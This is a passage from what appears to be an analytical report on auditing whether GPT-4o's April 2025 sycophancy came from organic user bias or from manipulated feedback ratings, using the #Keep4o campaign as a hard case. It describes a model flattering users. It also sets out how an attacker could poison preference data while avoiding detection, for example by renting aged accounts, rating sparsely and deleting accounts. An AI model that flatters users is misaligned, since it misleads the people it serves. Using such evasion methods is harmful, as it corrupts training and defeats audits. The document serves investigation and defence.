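The audit also requires knowing exactly which model wrote each reply, and a product name isn't precise enough. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. Yiwen Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that from September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch models mid-conversation when sensitive or emotional topics came up, whichever model the user had selected. #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026) adds that the screen could still show "ChatGPT 4o" when the response details indicated automatic selection. A user who gave a thumbs-down in such a conversation might have been rating GPT-4o, the model that replaced it or the switch itself.

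Outsiders can't recover the missing versions. Wu found that OpenAI removed the regularly updated "chatgpt-4o-latest" from its API in February 2026 without offering a dated copy of the later GPT-4o. The most recent fixed copy is from November 2024, five months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Only OpenAI could now run that update on new prompts, if it kept a copy.

### Do independent raters share the tilt?

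A developer can take a random sample of rated replies, hide the ratings, and assign each reply to several people who had no part in the original ratings and can't choose what they judge. Fake user accounts can't influence this panel. If its members like the agreeable replies as much as the users did, the users' preference for those replies is probably an ordinary human bias.

Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose users approved of 70% of the sampled replies and the panel only 50%. The gap could come from false ratings, or from users rewarding agreement, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture people are especially prone to do when they rate answers to their own questions. The panel may also miss what a user needed from the reply, or follow written instructions that users never saw.

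To help separate these explanations, the developer could also invite randomly chosen users to rate replies in their own conversations. Like the original raters, these users would have a stake in the answer, but an attacker couldn't volunteer for the group. If they approve of about 70% of comparable replies, people's fondness for their own views is enough to explain the disagreement. If they approve of about 50%, the people who rated without being asked are unusual in some way.

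Even that would not prove manipulation. Few users rate replies, and those who do may be the ones who most enjoy agreement. The developer could check this by looking separately at voluntary raters with long-established accounts and no suspicious links. If they also approve of about 70%, self-selection is the more likely explanation.

The test works well for large effects. With 400 replies in each group, a 20-point difference would be about six standard errors, far too large for chance. But a small attack could also change the outcome, as in the earlier example where 50,000 false approvals raised the approval rate from 58% to 60%. To detect a two-point difference, the developer would need about 4,800 replies in each group, and even then the difference would be only two standard errors from zero.

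The panel also has to be truly independent. Developers often test a reward model by checking its predictions against ratings they held back from training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the held-back ratings come from the same people who rated the training data, they contain the same bias, so a biased reward model will pass. An AI judge may similarly prefer the style of its own responses. GPT-4o judged some of the comparisons used to train Tülu 3, one of the open models discussed earlier. An investigator who used GPT-4o to decide whether GPT-4o's replies were too agreeable could get a misleadingly favourable answer.

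### The hard case of #Keep4o

Records that reveal coordination do not show whether the users involved were manipulators or part of an open campaign. #Keep4o shows how hard it could be to tell the two apart. The campaign formed in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In a message quoted by Willison, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

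The campaign organised in public. TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* (2026) reported that supporters were using Reddit and the #keep4o hashtag, and that almost 21,000 people had signed a petition. In a press release, the #keep4o community (2026) announced a "Global Cancellation Strike" for the day of the model's retirement, asked regulators to investigate OpenAI, and demanded the release of the model's weights, which would let others run it. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reported that more than thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February. By October, the petition had 23,930 signatures.

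No public source shows that supporters coordinated their thumbs ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Some opponents of the automatic switching urged people to post app-store reviews of ChatGPT, but those are ratings of the product rather than of its replies. The Decoder reported that heavy downvoting may have hidden some of OpenAI's answers to users on Reddit, but those votes were on comments by company staff, and many people can downvote an unpopular comment without coordinating.

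The #keep4o campaign's documents show how sincere people can produce records that look like an attack. Its *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026) provided email templates in German, English and French. Fifty customers who copied the same template could send nearly identical complaints, which a company might mistake for the work of one person with fifty addresses. Activity would also surge on the same days, because everyone was reacting to the same announcements.

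The reasons people gave suggest that many were sincere. Lai and a second researcher coded about 27% of the posts as expressing emotional attachment to the model and 13% as describing reliance on it, for instance at work. Posts written for an audience are imperfect evidence of motive, since people may exaggerate and an attacker could write the same things, but they are still better evidence than a thumbs rating.

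Supporters are hard to count, and the two figures here are for posts rather than people. The #Keep4o Community claims over 300,000 posts in the first three weeks and more than a million in all. Wu collected 61,846 posts from eight months, excluding replies and reposts, and could not include posts that people had deleted or made private.

OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but this figure was also disputed. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that 0.1% would be about 100,000 people. The #keep4o community objected that the total included some 800 million people who did not pay or could not select the model. A separate petition, quoted by 量子位, complained that ChatGPT kept moving people to GPT-5 unless they manually switched back. The objection about free users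 is sound if the aim was to measure preference, because people who were never offered GPT-4o couldn't have rejected it. Approval rates have the same problem, so to interpret them an investigator needs a record of who saw each reply and could have rated it.

If the campaign had used ratings and each of the petition's 23,930 signatories had given a thumbs-up to eleven warm, agreeable replies, they would have supplied about 263,000 approvals. That is more than the 250,000 that raised approval from 50% to 60% in the earlier example of a dataset of one million ratings. The approvals would have come from thousands of unconnected accounts, many of them old and paid for, so the increase would have looked widespread and survived the removal of the most active users. Only the dates, the preference for one model version and the public appeal would have distinguished it from organic bias. An attacker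 could also have hidden false ratings among the real ones during the same weeks.

Even after finding the appeal, the developer would have to decide what to do with the ratings. A supporter who gives a good GPT-5 reply a thumbs-down sincerely objects to the model, but the rating misrepresents the quality of the reply. The developer could reasonably leave such ratings out of training and record the campaign as a request about the product, counting each person once. The objection is that this lets a company set aside its customers' most effective form of protest. Lai argues that people turned to collective pressure partly because they felt they couldn't take their companion to another service. A company that leaves protest ratings out of training should have another way to hear the protest.

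Campaigners can also influence a model without rating anything. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that when OpenAI developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, it took into account feedback that some users preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and ...". If a later model turned out warmer, an investigator would need records of the company's design decisions as well as its preference data to find out why.

### Applying the records to GPT-4o

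The public evidence about the April 2025 update fits organic bias better than manipulation, though each piece of it has a weakness. The users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it, the model's behaviour changed after OpenAI changed how it used ratings, and the fault was broad.

The early approval came from an A/B test, and fake accounts could have taken part in it. Suppose 400 fake accounts gave a fifth of all thumbs ratings. A test that covered 1% of accounts would include about four of them, which would still give about a fifth of the test's thumbs ratings. But OpenAI also looked at usage patterns, and four accounts can't noticeably change the average return rate of thousands of users. If the New York Times was right that users returned more often to the version called "HH", that is better evidence of genuine approval than the thumbs ratings.

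However, honest users can like a sycophantic model regardless of what made it sycophantic. The A/B test suggests that ordinary people would have rewarded flattery, so false ratings are not needed to explain the sycophancy. The test does not establish what was in the ratings that OpenAI trained on.

People were mocking the model online within days of its release, but this quick backlash doesn't necessarily contradict the test. A thumbs-up applies to one reply, and someone who enjoys a compliment may be tired of compliments a few days later. OpenAI's remark that it had relied too much on short-term feedback fits this explanation. The people who complained in public may also have been different from those who clicked thumbs-up.

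The update added thumbs ratings as a new reward signal. This signal's weight in the formula above had been zero, so even ratings that had not changed for years could have started to push the model toward agreement. To manipulate the model, an attacker would have had to submit false ratings before the signal existed. That is possible, because ChatGPT had long displayed the buttons and anyone could have guessed that OpenAI might train on them. But the attacker would not have known whether the ratings would be used, and would have seen no result until April.

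The breadth of the fault makes an attack less likely, mainly because an attack that broad would be cheap only if OpenAI trained on a few thousand relevant ratings. It is also hard to see who would pay for a chatbot that flatters everybody, except perhaps a rival hoping to embarrass OpenAI.

The other two explanations are weaker still. The signal came from unpaid users, so cheating for pay can't have directly biased it. 量子位 dates the main petition to keep GPT-4o to April 2025, the month of the update. But the petition asked OpenAI to keep the model available, and the ratings used in the update must have come before the update was released.

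The cause may also lie partly outside the ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list other reasons why one model may seem more emotional than another, including deliberate design, features such as voice, system prompts and users' projections. OpenAI mentioned memory and newer data. Organic bias is the best-supported explanation for the ratings' contribution, but the size of that contribution is unknown, and a modest number of false ratings may have added to it.

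OpenAI could test this assessment with records it has not published:

- The number of thumbs ratings in the training data and the number of accounts they came from. Millions of ratings from millions of people would make an attack very unlikely to be the main cause.
- Approval of agreeable replies with and without the most active accounts and any groups of linked accounts. A large drop after removing linked accounts would be the strongest evidence of manipulation.
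- Approval of similar replies month by month before April 2025. A steady rate would favour organic bias, while a jump that matched no change to the product would need explaining.
- The rules for choosing and discarding ratings. A filter that kept only detailed or frequent feedback, for example, could have given a small group far more influence than its size suggests.
- The weight on each reward signal, and the results of retraining with one change left out at a time. If the flattery persisted without the thumbs signal, neither honest nor false thumbs ratings could have been its main cause.
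- The A/B results for each measure separately, with each user counted once.
- Independent judgments of the same replies that users rated.

OpenAI introduced and withdrew the update gradually, so for part of the release week some people had the new version while others had the old one. If OpenAI recorded which version produced each reply, it could compare ratings of the two versions from the same day, which would rule out differences caused by the news or the time of week. The comparison would be reliable only if people were chosen at random to receive the update first. It would also use ratings of the finished model, so it could not replace a check of the ratings used in training.

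### What developers keep, and for how long

Few investigators will have all these records. Preference datasets typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. They often include timestamps but are less likely to identify the raters. They often lack details of how the company assigned tasks, and usually contain nothing about workload, breaks or what else the rater had seen that day. With timestamps but no rater identities, an investigator could look for sudden shifts in the ratings but could not test whether a few accounts were responsible.

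Developers remove some of this information deliberately. As described earlier, Anthropic and Google keep rated conversations for years but detach them from users' accounts. For someone looking for fake accounts, knowing which ratings came from the same account would be more useful than having the text of the conversations.

A developer could keep ratings linked to accounts without keeping names by giving each account a random code. An investigator could then see that forty ratings came from one account without learning whose it was. However, a long series of conversations under one code may still identify a person through what they wrote. Where that risk is too great, the developer could calculate a few summary statistics before deleting the codes, such as the share of approvals from the most active 1% of accounts and the approval rate with those accounts excluded. The developer would have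 to choose these statistics in advance, and investigators could not use them later to test a new suspicion.

Privacy law limits how much a company may keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, keep it no longer than necessary and, with exceptions, erase it when the person it concerns asks. Coded records still count as personal data if the company can link the codes back to people. A company may keep records for a legitimate purpose such as security, but it has to justify both the purpose and the period. The possibility of a future investigation is a weak justification for keeping every conversation indefinitely.

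Deletion also makes it harder to repeat a training run. If users have erased conversations since the original run, a new run on the remaining data may produce a different model, and the investigator will not know whether the missing ratings caused the difference. Dishonest raters have a reason to delete their accounts, since doing so could remove evidence of what they did.

Feedback from business customers is also incomplete. OpenAI turns feedback sharing off by default for organisations that use its models through the developer service, and only an owner can turn it on. Organisations with an agreement that OpenAI will retain none of their data can't opt in. When an organisation shares feedback from the testing page, its members see a thumbs-down button, and clicking it can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point. This feedback would overrepresent complaints and leave out the most privacy-conscious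 customers.

Paid ratings raise a different problem: the vendor may hold the account details, working times and assignment logs, while the developer receives only the finished labels. A vendor that discovers cheating may also be reluctant to tell its client. Developers can reduce the problem by contractually requiring vendors to supply a code for each worker, the time of each judgment and the instructions that applied at that time. If a worker has rented out their account, however, the code will correspond to the wrong person.

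Official rules on training records are too general for this kind of investigation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, how they selected and filtered it, and how they looked for unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market, such as GPT-4o, got two more years to comply. Regulators can request this documentation, while the public gets only a summary. The European Commission's 2025 template for the summary includes a question about whether the developer trained on people's interactions with the model, but none about how many people supplied ratings, how the developer checked the ratings or how much weight they carried.

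Even complete records would not expose every attacker. An attacker could rent established accounts, ask ordinary questions, and rate only a few replies from each account, months apart. The likelihood test and a search for linked accounts would then find almost nothing. A developer might see that approval had risen, confirm that independent raters disagreed, and show by retraining that the ratings had changed the model, but still not know whether the people who gave them were dishonest or just liked what they read.
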